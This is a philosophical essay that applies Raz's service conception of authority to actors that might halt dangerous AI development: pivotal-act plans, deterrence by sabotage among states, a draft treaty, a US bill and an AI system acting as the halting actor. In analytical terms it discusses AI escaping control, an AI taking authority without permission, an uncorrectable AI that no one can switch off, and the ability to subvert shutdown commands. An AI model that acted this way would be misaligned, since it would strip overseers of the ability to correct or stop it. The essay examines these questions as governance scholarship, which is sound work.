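# The service conception of authority applied to an actor that halts dangerous AI development

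## What the service conception says, and the actor it is applied to

The service conception of authority is a theory in legal and political philosophy about when people have a duty to do what another person or body tells them. Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a philosopher of law who taught at Oxford and later at Columbia, developed it. In outline, an authority is legitimate when the people under it act better on reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. The authority serves its subjects in this way, and it has legitimate power over them only where it does so.

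Philosophers have mostly applied the theory to states and their laws. It can also be applied to an actor that stops AI development it judges dangerous, which might be a company, a state, a treaty body or an AI system. Whether this actor could have authority over the developers it stops is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous or whether a stop would be wise. A person can be right that a laboratory ought to shut down a project without having the power to make it the laboratory's duty to do so.

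### Authority, advice, expertise and force

Practical authority is the power to give others duties to act by telling them what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) contrasts it with theoretical authority. A doctor's diagnosis gives her patient a reason to believe something, whereas a practical authority's directive gives its subject a reason to do something, whether or not the subject comes to share the view behind it. A competent engineer who reports that an AI system is unsafe has theoretical authority, and an official who orders the engineer's employer to switch the system off claims practical authority.

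Knowing more than other people does not by itself give someone authority over them. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy", and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether a superintelligent AI could govern, counts it among the main challenges to such a government.

Advice leaves the decision with the person who receives it, so if she ignores good advice she may be foolish, but she has broken no duty to follow it. A binding directive creates a duty because of its source, and the same source could have created a different duty by issuing a different directive. If a legislature with authority sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers have a duty to keep to 55, and if it had chosen 50, they would have had a duty to keep to 50. David Owens, in *What Is the Problem with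 Authority*, holds that when a subordinate obeys a binding command, responsibility for the act passes to the superior. Owens also doubts that an authority's greater wisdom wholly removes the sting of being commanded, and any theory that justifies authority by its better results has to address that doubt.

Force can secure the same behaviour without creating any duty. Someone who cuts the power to a data centre stops the work inside it, but does not give the staff a duty to stop. De facto authority lies between force and legitimate authority. Its holder exercises power over people and claims legitimacy, whether or not the claim is true. Most governments have at least de facto authority, because many of their subjects, or at least their officials, believe the claim. Legitimate authority is practical authority that its holder really has.

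### The two problems Raz starts from

One of the problems is theoretical. A duty usually rests on some fact about the world. For example, a driver must slow down near a school because there are children about. But an authority seems able to create a duty merely by expressing the intention to create one. Once it speaks, the subject is no longer free to go on, although nothing else has changed. People have a similar power when they make promises, but they use it to bind themselves, while an authority binds someone else.

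The other problem is moral. Raz (2006) centres *The Problem of Authority* on the question of what could justify subjecting one's will to the will of another. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had answered in 1970 that nothing could. On his view, every rational person has a duty always to act on her own assessment of right and wrong. She fails in that duty if she does something only because an authority told her to, so no state that demands such obedience is legitimate.

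Raz replies that a person may act worse by insisting on deciding for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings of this reply. On the milder reading, the subject still exercises her autonomy, because she judges, on good grounds, that she will do better by following this authority on these matters, and then follows it. The bolder reading drops the duty of autonomy and requires only that the authority reliably bring her conduct into line with the reasons that apply to her, even reasons she has never considered. The difference matters a good deal when subjects cannot follow an actor's reasoning, since only the milder reading requires them to have grounds for trusting the actor.

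### The theses and conditions

The dependence thesis concerns how an authority should decide. Raz wrote in 1986 that its directives "should be based on reasons which already independently apply to the subjects". One of his examples is rules on the safety of medicines. People had reason not to swallow poison before there was any regulator. A rule against a toxic drug rests on that reason, but a rule against a harmless drug, made to protect the sales of a minister's friend, does not. The relevant reasons include what people owe to others, so a directive can satisfy the thesis and still cost its subjects money or harm them more seriously.

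The normal justification thesis tests whether an authority is legitimate. The normal ground for saying that an authority has power over someone is that she is likely to conform better to her reasons by accepting its directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For most patients, an authority on medicines passes this test easily, because patients cannot run trials or read the results well. Raz's other example, the person in charge at the scene of an accident, passes for a different reason. The bystanders all have reason to help the injured, but if they act separately they will crowd the same victim while nobody stops the traffic. The person who takes charge and hands out tasks may know no more first aid than the rest, but she passes the test if the injured get help sooner when people do as she tells them.

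Since the comparison is with the subject's own performance, its result can differ from person to person. A pharmacologist may do as well without the drug regulator as with it, at least on the drugs she studies. Authority under this theory is therefore piecemeal, holding over some people on some matters and not over others. States generally claim far more authority than this, and Raz doubts that they have all the authority they claim.

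Under pre-emption, a binding directive replaces some of the subject's other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, quotes Raz's formula that the decision "is also meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". Raz analyses such a directive as both a reason to do the act and a second-order reason not to act on certain considerations for or against it. The subject may still think about those considerations, and may say in public that the authority got them wrong, but she may not act on them. How much a directive displaces depends on its scope. A manager's instruction can displace an employee's view that another method would be quicker, while leaving in place the objection that the required method is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, a valid order to stop training an AI system would displace the developer's own estimate that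 the training was safe enough, but not the developer's duty to keep a hospital's existing software running.

Raz thinks replacement follows from the normal justification thesis, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a patient facing a hundred yes-or-no choices about medicines would get 70 right alone and 95 right by following the regulator. The two disagree in 31 cases, and the regulator is right in 28 of them. If she follows the regulator's rules except where her own reading of the evidence goes against them, she gains three cases and loses 28. That leaves her with 70 right, the same as if she had decided alone. The point does not depend on these particular figures. A subject who reopens every question on its merits loses the advantage that gave her a reason to follow the authority.

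An obvious objection is that it is irrational to ignore the facts of a case, especially when they show that the rule is wrong. Raz answers that a subject can watch for clear mistakes without looking for less obvious ones. In the example, the patient could safely disobey in the three cases where she is right if those cases were easy to spot, say because of a misprint in the dosage. This reply works only to the extent that subjects can recognise clear mistakes without fully reviewing each decision. They often can with medicines, but it is much less clear what would count as a clear mistake in a forecast about a technology nobody has built yet.

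The independence condition requires that, on the matter in question, acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. A body that would improve its subjects' choices may therefore lack authority over some of those choices. Government psychologists might choose a man's friends better than he does, but he would still have no duty to accept their selection. A friend with good taste might pick a better present for one's mother, but it is more important to choose it oneself. Hardly anyone has a similar interest in working out for themselves which pills are toxic, or in making their own plan at a road accident while injured people need help.

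The knowability condition requires that subjects be able to find out, by reasonable inquiry, that the authority is legitimate. This follows from the purpose of the account, because an authority can help people conform to their reasons only if they can tell it apart from the many others who want their obedience. Otherwise they will follow a good authority only by luck. At the accident, a bystander can see within seconds that the others are following one woman's instructions and that the instructions make sense. People can check a drug regulator's public record. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, subjects of a superintelligent ruler would not have to understand its reasoning, only to assess its track record, though a very wide gap in ability threatens even that. Philosophers disagree about exactly which facts subjects must be able to know.

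### A duty to obey and a right to be obeyed

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall has made the best-known objection to the normal justification thesis. If a client would do better with her money by following her financial adviser's instructions exactly, the thesis seems to imply that the adviser has authority over her. Yet if she ignores the instructions, the adviser has no right to demand that she comply or to hold her to account, because the adviser lacks standing. A person or body has standing when it is entitled to give an order and to hold others to account for disobeying it.

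According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz replies by separating having a duty from owing obedience to an authority, which Darwall treats together. The thesis establishes that a subject has a duty, in the sense of a reason that binds her whatever she wants and displaces competing reasons. It was never meant to show that the authority has a right to her obedience. A defender can add that the adviser example is weak, because nobody has to pursue wealth and the adviser's instructions are really recommendations for people who want it. An AI developer cannot use this second reply, because if its work threatens other people's lives, its reasons to avoid the harm do not depend on its goals.

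The case of George, which Thomas Christiano adapted from an example by Bernard Williams, is harder for Raz. George opposes the Nazis but accepts their offer to run a chemical weapons factory because he knows he will be worse at it than anyone else they could appoint. By doing as they direct, he slows weapons production more than he could in any other way, so the Nazis seem to pass the test with respect to him. One can say, with Raz, that they have only a power to change his duties and no right to rule him. But the encyclopedia entry describes it as perverse to credit them with any authority, and this seems correct. As a repair, Nathan Adams (2018) proposes that to have standing, an authority must also be sufficiently trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with its power over other people's duties.

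Much the same difficulty arises with AI. A company with a record of deceit might order its rivals to stop while continuing its own work. The rivals might well comply better with the reasons that apply to them if they stopped, but it would still be odd to conclude that this company was entitled to give the order. Whether developers would act better by obeying is therefore a separate question from whether this particular actor may give the order.

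### From 1979 to 2006

Raz developed the view over some thirty years. He came from Jerusalem to Oxford in 1964 to write a doctorate under H. L. A. Hart, then the leading legal philosopher in English. *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) worked out the idea of a reason not to act on other reasons, and *The Authority of Law* (1979) applied it to authority, treating authority as a power to change what people have reason to do. According to *Joseph Raz* (Finnis 2025), a memoir by a colleague who taught alongside him for decades, Oxford University Press suggested in 1980 that Raz write a book on political theory. That book, *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), contains the classic statement of the dependence thesis, the normal justification thesis and pre-emption.

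Critics found the account too bare. In the abstract of his 2006 article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, Raz concedes that it is "thin, relying on very few ideas" and says he will modify it in some ways as well as defend it. He adds the independence condition, which he had discussed in print by 1989, to the normal justification thesis as a second requirement, and he makes the knowability requirement explicit. Much of the defence answers moderate critics who think that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could supply that bond. A halting actor should be held to the 2006 version because it requires more than the 1986 version.

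### The actor that halts AI development

A halting actor is one that stops, or orders a stop to, AI development it judges dangerous. Its subjects are the people and organisations it claims to bind, above all frontier developers, who build the most capable AI systems of their time. The case for having such an actor is that sufficiently advanced AI could escape human control and kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. One developer's caution cannot remove this danger, because a less careful developer may build the same thing a little later. On this argument, someone must therefore be able to stop all developers.

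In late 2026 several companies are in the position the argument describes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available systems, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind, so a halt by one company would leave capable rivals at work. The strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the leading laboratories' own research. Methods for monitoring these systems and aligning them with what people intend are imperfect. These facts do not prove that a halt is necessary.

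Some who accept the argument have concluded that the first group to build a safe and very powerful AI should use it to shut down every other project. This is the best-known example of a pivotal act. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, who defined it as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. They meant the definition to be strict, so it excludes useful research and anything else that improves the odds only a little. *"Pivotal Acts" Means Something Specific* dates the spread of the term to 2020 and after, and its author suspects that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. In arguments about a halt, the term usually refers more narrowly to a decisive action, typically by one actor using advanced AI, that ends the danger from other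 AI projects.

Opponents of such plans deny that the conclusion follows. A company that sees danger coming can show its evidence to governments and other outsiders, who can then regulate everyone, and a company known to be planning an attack on its rivals' hardware gives those rivals cause to race and to fear it. That dispute is largely about consequences, whereas the service conception is about authority. An actor that sabotages its rivals' chips has given no order, so there is nothing for anyone to obey. The sabotage might be justifiable in an emergency, as breaking down a door sometimes is, or it might be a crime, but it is not an exercise of practical authority in either case. The question of authority arises when the actor tells developers to stop and claims that they now have a duty to do so, or when it tells them not to interfere or rebuild after it has stopped them by force.

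Anyone judging such a claim to authority must first settle who gives the order, what it forbids and whom it is meant to bind. The next step is to identify the reasons that developers and the public already have, since the dependence thesis requires an order to rest on them. Applying the normal justification thesis then means asking whether the race between developers is a coordination problem that an authority would solve, how each developer would fare by obeying, and how reasonable disagreement about the risk affects the comparison. The independence condition and the objection that nobody consented come next, followed by knowability and the evidence an actor could gather before it halts anything. Limits and mistaken orders come last, because how far a mistaken order binds depends on why it bound anyone in the first place.

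## Naming the actor, its orders and the people bound by them

Applying the normal justification thesis requires naming an actor, specifying what it orders and listing the people the order addresses. Some well-known plans for stopping dangerous AI consist mostly of disabling equipment and contain no order.

### Naked power and claimed authority

Raz distinguishes de facto authority from naked power. A person with naked power gets compliance by frightening people, manipulating them or physically stopping them, and need not claim that they owe it to her. A de facto authority may also use threats, but it claims that people have a duty to obey it. A tax office that threatens people with prison claims that they have a duty to pay, while a robber who takes a wallet at gunpoint makes no such claim about his victim. The tax office may be mistaken, but we can use the service conception to test its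 claim.

The word "legitimate" is ambiguous here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists outside political philosophy study whether citizens by and large accept a state's authority, and they often use "legitimate" in that descriptive sense. A survey of AI developers could settle whether a treaty body was legitimate in that sense but not in Raz's, because developers might accept a body they would do better to ignore, or reject one they ought to obey.

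Suppose a company disables a rival's computing cluster without issuing any order. The service conception concerns orders, so it doesn't settle whether the sabotage was justified. The company would need some other justification, such as defending people in danger, which would set its own limits on how much damage the company may do.

On Tuesday the company tells the rival not to rebuild. If it means that the rival now has a duty to leave the cluster as it is, it claims practical authority, and the rival can ask whether complying would help it act better on its own reasons. If the company means only that it will wreck any replacement, it has made a threat. A threat gives the rival a reason not to spend money on rebuilding, but only while the rival believes it. One test is what the company thinks the rival should do if nobody could detect the rebuilding. If the company claims authority, it must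 hold that the rival should still leave the cluster alone.

A valid order on Tuesday does not turn sabotage on Monday into an exercise of authority. The two acts need separate justifications, and an actor could be justified in either one but not the other.

### Effectiveness and the right to use force

One of the two requirements Raz adds for political authority is that it be effective, because much of what governments do for people depends on most of them complying. A rule about which side of the road to drive on helps nobody if half the drivers ignore it. A private institute that orders all frontier developers to stop may be right about the danger, but if only one developer complies, that developer has given up its work while the others carry on. The institute may still be worth listening to as an adviser.

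Himma, in *The Nature of Authority*, goes further by making power part of what authority is. On this account, authoritative directives come from beings who can impose their will on their subjects, and who back the directives with a threat serious enough to deter as much disobedience as the system must deter to achieve its ends at all. A treaty secretariat that could only publish appeals would then have no authority of any kind. Raz's version seems to fit more cases, since a person who takes charge at a road accident may have authority over the bystanders without having any sanctions to threaten. The difference matters little for a halt, because a developer with billions of dollars at stake is unlikely to stop merely because someone sensible has taken charge.

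Requiring effectiveness favours powerful actors, which should make us uneasy. The company with the most capable AI might be the only actor able to stop everyone else, and it might also be the one that most needs to be stopped. But effectiveness is only a necessary condition for authority, so a powerful candidate must still pass the other tests.

The other requirement is a right to use force. Governments back their directives with coercion, but a duty to obey does not by itself entitle anyone to coerce. A man may have a duty to keep a promise to his friend, but the friend may not lock him in a room until he does. Similarly, even if a laboratory had a duty to follow a treaty body's order to pause, that duty alone would not entitle the body to destroy the laboratory's building if it refused. A halting actor's enforcement therefore needs a separate justification, which is likely to be harder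 to give as the means get more violent.

### A developer using its own AI against other projects

Yudkowsky's pivotal act is the most extreme proposal under discussion. The actor is the first developer to have a suitable AI, and the act affects every other AI project, the chip industry and the governments that host them. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying the world's specialised AI chips, which he offers to indicate how much power the act would take, not as a workable plan.

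Destroying the chips once would not count as a pivotal act, because factories would make more. Something would have to keep people from rebuilding, and the proposal is vague about what. One sceptic asked what the successful team would do the next morning, when every government regards it as an enemy. It would have to defend itself against all of them, and then either replace them or persuade them to cooperate. At that point it would be ruling, and its claim to authority would begin. That claim would extend far beyond AI training and the people who do it. A defender replied that the team need not antagonise governments, since its AI could win the public over with propaganda. That would avoid a war, but manipulating people into compliance is still naked power.

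Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, set out the main objections to such plans in 2022. He thinks their defenders mistakenly assess the act without the intention that has to precede it. A developer must spend years hiring people and building systems for the purpose before it can disable its rivals. Other laboratories and governments will become afraid and start racing as soon as they notice these preparations. The developer's staff will also find it harder to trust one another, since each knows that the others are willing to impose their will on the world by force.

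Critch can accept that humanity should have some way to shut down hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI system has escaped control or a country is developing one recklessly. But he objects to AI developers planning the shutdown. Under the service conception, he is right to focus on the actor, because the same shutdown can have quite different standing depending on who orders it.

Critch's alternative was regulation prompted by demonstrations to outsiders. His opponents replied that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, despite many frightening demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulating it. They added that AI should be harder to ban, because everyone understands what a plague is and because AI involves far more money. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first. Another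 participant thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how other people would react.

Nobody in the exchange produced a calculation to support that figure, so it should not carry much weight. The gain-of-function argument is better, but it shows only that governments are slow. It gives no reason to believe that a company could do the job instead. A ban can be very difficult and still be the only acceptable way to stop AI development.

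A more moderate reply is that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act is a bad idea, but a responsible team that happens to have the necessary AI should still use it. If careful developers all accepted this norm, they would have less reason to race each other, since each would be content for another to get the AI first. But the team would still have to judge whether its own AI is safe enough to use, when it is most afraid that a rival's is not. The norm also makes the authority problem worse, because developers who learn of a halt only when their machines stop have had no chance to examine the actor beforehand.

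### States that deter each other by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) give the power to halt AI development to states rather than companies. They expect a state that saw a rival nearing dominance through AI to sabotage the rival's project, covertly at first, then by openly attacking data centres if that failed. Since each great power can do this to the others, none can safely bid for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the great powers' position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities.

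Every great power in this scheme is both a halting actor and a target. Each threatens the others and need not claim that they have a duty to comply. If China refrains from a project only because it expects American sabotage, the threat gives it no reason to hold back once it can protect its data centres. Deterrence of this kind might well prevent a catastrophe, but it involves no exercise of authority that the service conception could justify.

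That could change if the states involved agreed on which projects were off limits and began to treat the limits as binding. A state that pursued a prohibited project would then be breaking a rule as well as taking a risk. However, the authority would belong to the agreement or the body that administered it, rather than to the state most capable of sabotage.

### An international agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with which Yudkowsky is associated. The actor in their draft is a coalition of governments, which the United States and China would lead through an Executive Council that initially has no other members. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, and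 either country could veto its decisions.

The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. No one may use more than 10²⁴ of them to train a system, or more than 10²³ to train an existing system further. Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs prior written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. No one needs permission to use less than 10²². The upper limit is strict even by the standards of 2025, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but they limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

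The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The parties would ban some research, chiefly into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, as well as funding, teaching or publishing it. Specialised uses such as medical diagnosis would be exempt. The coalition would keep these rules in force until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades.

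Like most treaties, the agreement directly binds the states that join it. They would pass laws against the prohibited work, so a developer in California would usually receive its orders from the US government. The technical body could also order a pause in a particular training run if monitoring found worrying behaviour. The agreement would also affect individual researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work, but a ban on teaching would affect many people who have never worked for a frontier developer. Different reasons apply to a researcher who loses her field and a government that loses a strategic programme, so the agreement could have authority over one and not the other.

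Smaller member states have little say over the rules that bind them. The Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus, while other parties may only recommend changes. In an emergency, the director-general can change the training limits immediately for up to thirty days. A member may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but must first give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues defend concentrating power in the United States and China on the grounds that these countries have the most advanced AI and that an agreement with few decision-makers can adapt quickly. Both reasons concern the agreement's effectiveness, and neither explains why a country such as Brazil should regard an amendment made by the United States and China as binding.

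Enforcement starts with sanctions and other diplomatic pressure. As a last resort, a party may sabotage a project, seize its chips or attack its facilities if there is credible evidence of a violation and the action is necessary and proportionate. The party must publish its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Yudkowsky's proposal has no equivalent to these restraints. They are weakest when the attacker is the United States or China, because the Council acts only by consensus and either country could block a finding against itself.

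The draft permits such attacks on countries that never joined, and justifies them by the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. A state may use force in self-defence without having authority over its target, just as a householder may fight off a burglar without having the right to give him orders. For countries outside the agreement, the coalition is therefore closer to the deterring states that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe than to a government. It could try to claim authority over those countries as well, but it would need a separate argument.

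Part of the draft is also out of date. It mainly restricts training, and Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by being used. They warned that if developers trained systems that could do a substantial share of AI research, a halt would also have to cover the use of those systems, which would require more invasive monitoring. AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so a halting actor that copied the 2025 limits unchanged might impose the full burden of a halt without stopping progress toward superintelligence.

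### A national law

A bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 offers a more familiar kind of actor. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes two orders. One permanently forbids any person or entity from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The other pauses advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that after the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

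The penalties are severe but come from ordinary criminal and company law. A person who tried to get round the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

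A developer would have trouble working out exactly what the permanent ban forbids. The sponsors' definition covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. It separately covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti describes the first part more narrowly, as applying to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. If "match" is enough, the ban might apply to products with millions of users, because the strongest systems on sale in late 2026 already do many kinds of skilled work. An order can hardly pre-empt a developer's own judgement if the developer cannot tell which of its projects the order covers. The numerical limits in the international draft are cruder, but a developer can tell in advance whether it will cross them.

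The law would bind people within American jurisdiction, where the federal government is plainly effective, but not a laboratory in Beijing. The sponsors would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against the development of superintelligence elsewhere. Export controls may well slow a foreign developer by withholding chips, but they don't give it a duty to stop.

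Some of the people the bill would restrict want it. Cappelletti reports that some employees at AI companies have endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. The heads of several developers have called in general terms for more government oversight. Such support would help a new agency to be effective, but it does not settle whether the agency would be legitimate. The employees who endorsed the bill are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

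The bill currently binds nobody. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but President Trump, who would normally have to sign the bill, has resisted calls for stricter oversight. A developer might still have good reasons to stop before any law is in force, but the law's authority can't give it a duty to stop until then.

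### An AI system as the halting actor

In Yudkowsky's proposal, a company uses an AI to stop its rivals. The company is the actor because it decides on the halt and directs the AI. The AI would be the actor if it judged for itself that development had become dangerous and told people to stop. Governments might set up a system for this purpose, or a system might take the role without permission. Either way, it would probably have to be more capable than the people it commanded, at least at judging AI risk, since otherwise they would have little reason to defer to it.

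*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, by Tony Rost, examines a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate. Rost thinks theories of government have always taken for granted that rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in intellect, and he has devised a framework of six dimensions to find out what fails when they are not. The dimensions, in brief, are:

- **Legitimacy:** whether the arrangement meets the conditions of some defensible theory of political authority, of which Raz's is one.
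- **Accountability:** whether people can see what the authority does, make it justify itself and impose consequences on it.
- **Corrigibility:** whether identifiable human institutions can correct it or shut it down, without needing abilities greater than their own.
- **Non-domination:** whether the governed can contest and control its power, even if it never abuses that power.
- **Subsidiarity:** whether it acts only on matters that lower levels of government have shown they cannot handle.
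- **Resilience:** whether it copes with stress without sudden collapse.

Rost first applies the framework to existing unelected institutions, such as central banks and constitutional courts. Their members know more about their subjects than the public does, but legislators can still supervise them. With a superintelligent authority, he finds structural failures on four of the six dimensions. Better institutional design might repair two of them, which concern the limits of the mandate and resilience. He sees no such repair for the other two. Citizens could not follow the reasons for the authority's decisions, and they could not control a power that permanently outmatched them. The checks also tend to fail together, because each relies on the same human ability to oversee the system. For example, a court that cannot understand what the AI did cannot help a legislature that doesn't understand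 it either.

These results leave open whether an AI could have authority in Raz's sense. Rost treats all six dimensions as necessary conditions, but he admits that actual institutions do not satisfy all of them perfectly. Raz does not generally require that subjects be able to control an authority, so an AI could fail on non-domination and still satisfy the normal justification thesis. An AI whose only power was to stop certain training runs would also have a much smaller mandate than a government. But Rost expects constant pressure to enlarge such a mandate, because a system that is better than any human institution at one task will probably be better at the next. A system charged with preventing dangerous training might soon have grounds to supervise chip factories and then universities.

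If a halting AI is corrigible, so that human institutions can switch it off, the halt lasts only as long as those institutions want it to. A government eager to resume development could start by switching the AI off. A halt enforced by an AI that no one can switch off is more secure, but no one can correct that AI when it is wrong, and it is itself the kind of powerful system outside human control that the halt was meant to prevent. The corrigible AI is much safer. The people who can switch it off also share responsibility for its order to halt, and a developer who receives the order should examine those people's claim to authority as well as the AI's.

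## Listing the reasons that developers and the public already have

A list of the reasons that a halting order has to serve must include the reasons against stopping as well as those in favour.

### Facts, wishes and profits

For Raz, a reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, and it can apply to someone who is unaware of it. If the bridge ahead has collapsed, a driver has a reason to brake even if she thinks the road is clear. Kirby (2017) adds in *The Service Conception* that on Raz's view all reasons for action derive from something of value, so wanting to do something is not enough to give someone a reason to do it. The head of an AI company may want to be the first to build superintelligence, but the company has a reason to build it only if building it would be good in some way.

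Profit matters because of what it pays for. A developer that would go bankrupt in a halt has reasons against stopping, because its employees would lose their salaries and its customers would lose a service they rely on. A fall in its share price matters only through losses of this kind. Personal projects carry more weight than wishes, since Raz thinks people partly create their own reasons by committing to causes and careers. A researcher who has spent twenty years on machine learning has a reason to continue that someone without that commitment lacks. Other reasons may outweigh it, but a halting actor can't dismiss it as a mere preference.

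On the service conception, people can be wrong about their own reasons. A halting actor may be right when it tells a developer that the developer has overlooked a strong reason to stop. But the actor can also be wrong about the developer's reasons, even if it is sincere.

### General reasons and the specific reasons inside them

People already have a reason to give a fair share of their resources to the common good, but they have no reason to send the tax office exactly £3,412 until a tax law exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general reason as its example of one that a directive can rest on. Once a fair and workable tax system is running, the reason to pay the sum it sets falls under the general reason, because paying is how a person acts on it.

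Nesting explains why an authority may use means that its subjects could not use themselves. A tax office may audit citizens, although they may not audit each other, because audits help ensure that everyone pays a fair share. Similarly, each developer has a reason not to help cause a catastrophe, but no prior reason to keep a training run below 10²⁴ operations. An international body could turn the first reason into such a limit and inspect every data centre, which no single company could do to its rivals.

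The idea is easy to abuse, because preventing disaster is such a broad reason that almost any order can be defended as serving it. That reason supports a ban on teaching machine learning only if the ban makes disaster less likely, and even then the students' reasons to learn the subject count against it.

### What each group has at stake

Frontier developers have a reason not to expose other people to a serious risk of death. Its strength depends on the size of the risk, which is in dispute. They also have reasons to protect their own staff and to keep any promises they have made about safety. They can cite the jobs they provide and the good their systems might do as reasons not to stop. Many would add that a more reckless company would take their place. If that is true, it is also a reason, but only against stopping while others continue.

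The benefits that developers cite need checking. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2024. One predicts a leap in prosperity, and the other predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett points out that the people who appear most prominently as beneficiaries, those suffering from disease and poverty in the developing world, had no part in writing either essay. The predictions may still be accurate. But a company that wants to continue development and a body that wants to stop it both have a stake in the decision, so neither is an impartial judge of what sick people in poor countries have reason to want.

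Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have most of the same reasons. But unlike a company that sells access to a model, they cannot withdraw it when a danger comes to light, so their reason for caution is strongest before release. Open release also has benefits, because outside researchers can examine the model closely and users in poorer countries can run it without a foreign company's permission. A halt that covered only new training would largely preserve these benefits for existing models, along with the dangers.

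States have reasons to protect their residents and not to endanger people abroad. They also have reasons to maintain their defences and pay for hospitals, and advanced AI might help with both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists ways a pause could backfire, including several that directly concern states. Parties to an agreement might cheat in secret, and the apparatus needed to catch them might push the world towards totalitarianism. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. Bostrom considers such failures quite plausible but gives no probabilities for them. Many are objections to particular designs for a pause more than to halting itself. For example, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research on chips and training methods, which should reduce the danger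 of a sudden jump but requires a larger enforcement apparatus.

Ordinary people don't train frontier models, so a halt would directly require little of them except not helping others evade it. It would lower their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe but delay any benefits they might get from advanced AI. A five-year delay might do very little harm to a healthy twenty-year-old, while a patient with a fatal disease could lose her only chance of a cure.

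### The cost of delay

Bostrom has made the most detailed recent case that delay would do great harm. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that did what people intended might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it and would have 1,400 with it, which is the average if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. These figures compare only average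 lifespans and do not show that such risks are acceptable, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once.

A halt is usually a choice to wait, so Bostrom's timing model is more relevant. Waiting lets safety work reduce the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the initial risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait at all. With the lifespans above, an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of about eight months. At 50% the wait is about nine years. A wait of 28 years requires something like an initial risk of 95% that falls by only 2% a year.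 Allowing for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives makes the waits somewhat longer.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then test it, so he favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. On this view, an order that stops training much earlier adds less safety for each year of delay. But the plan assumes that developers can contain a finished system while they study it. If the system might escape during the tests, the pause needs to come before anyone builds it.

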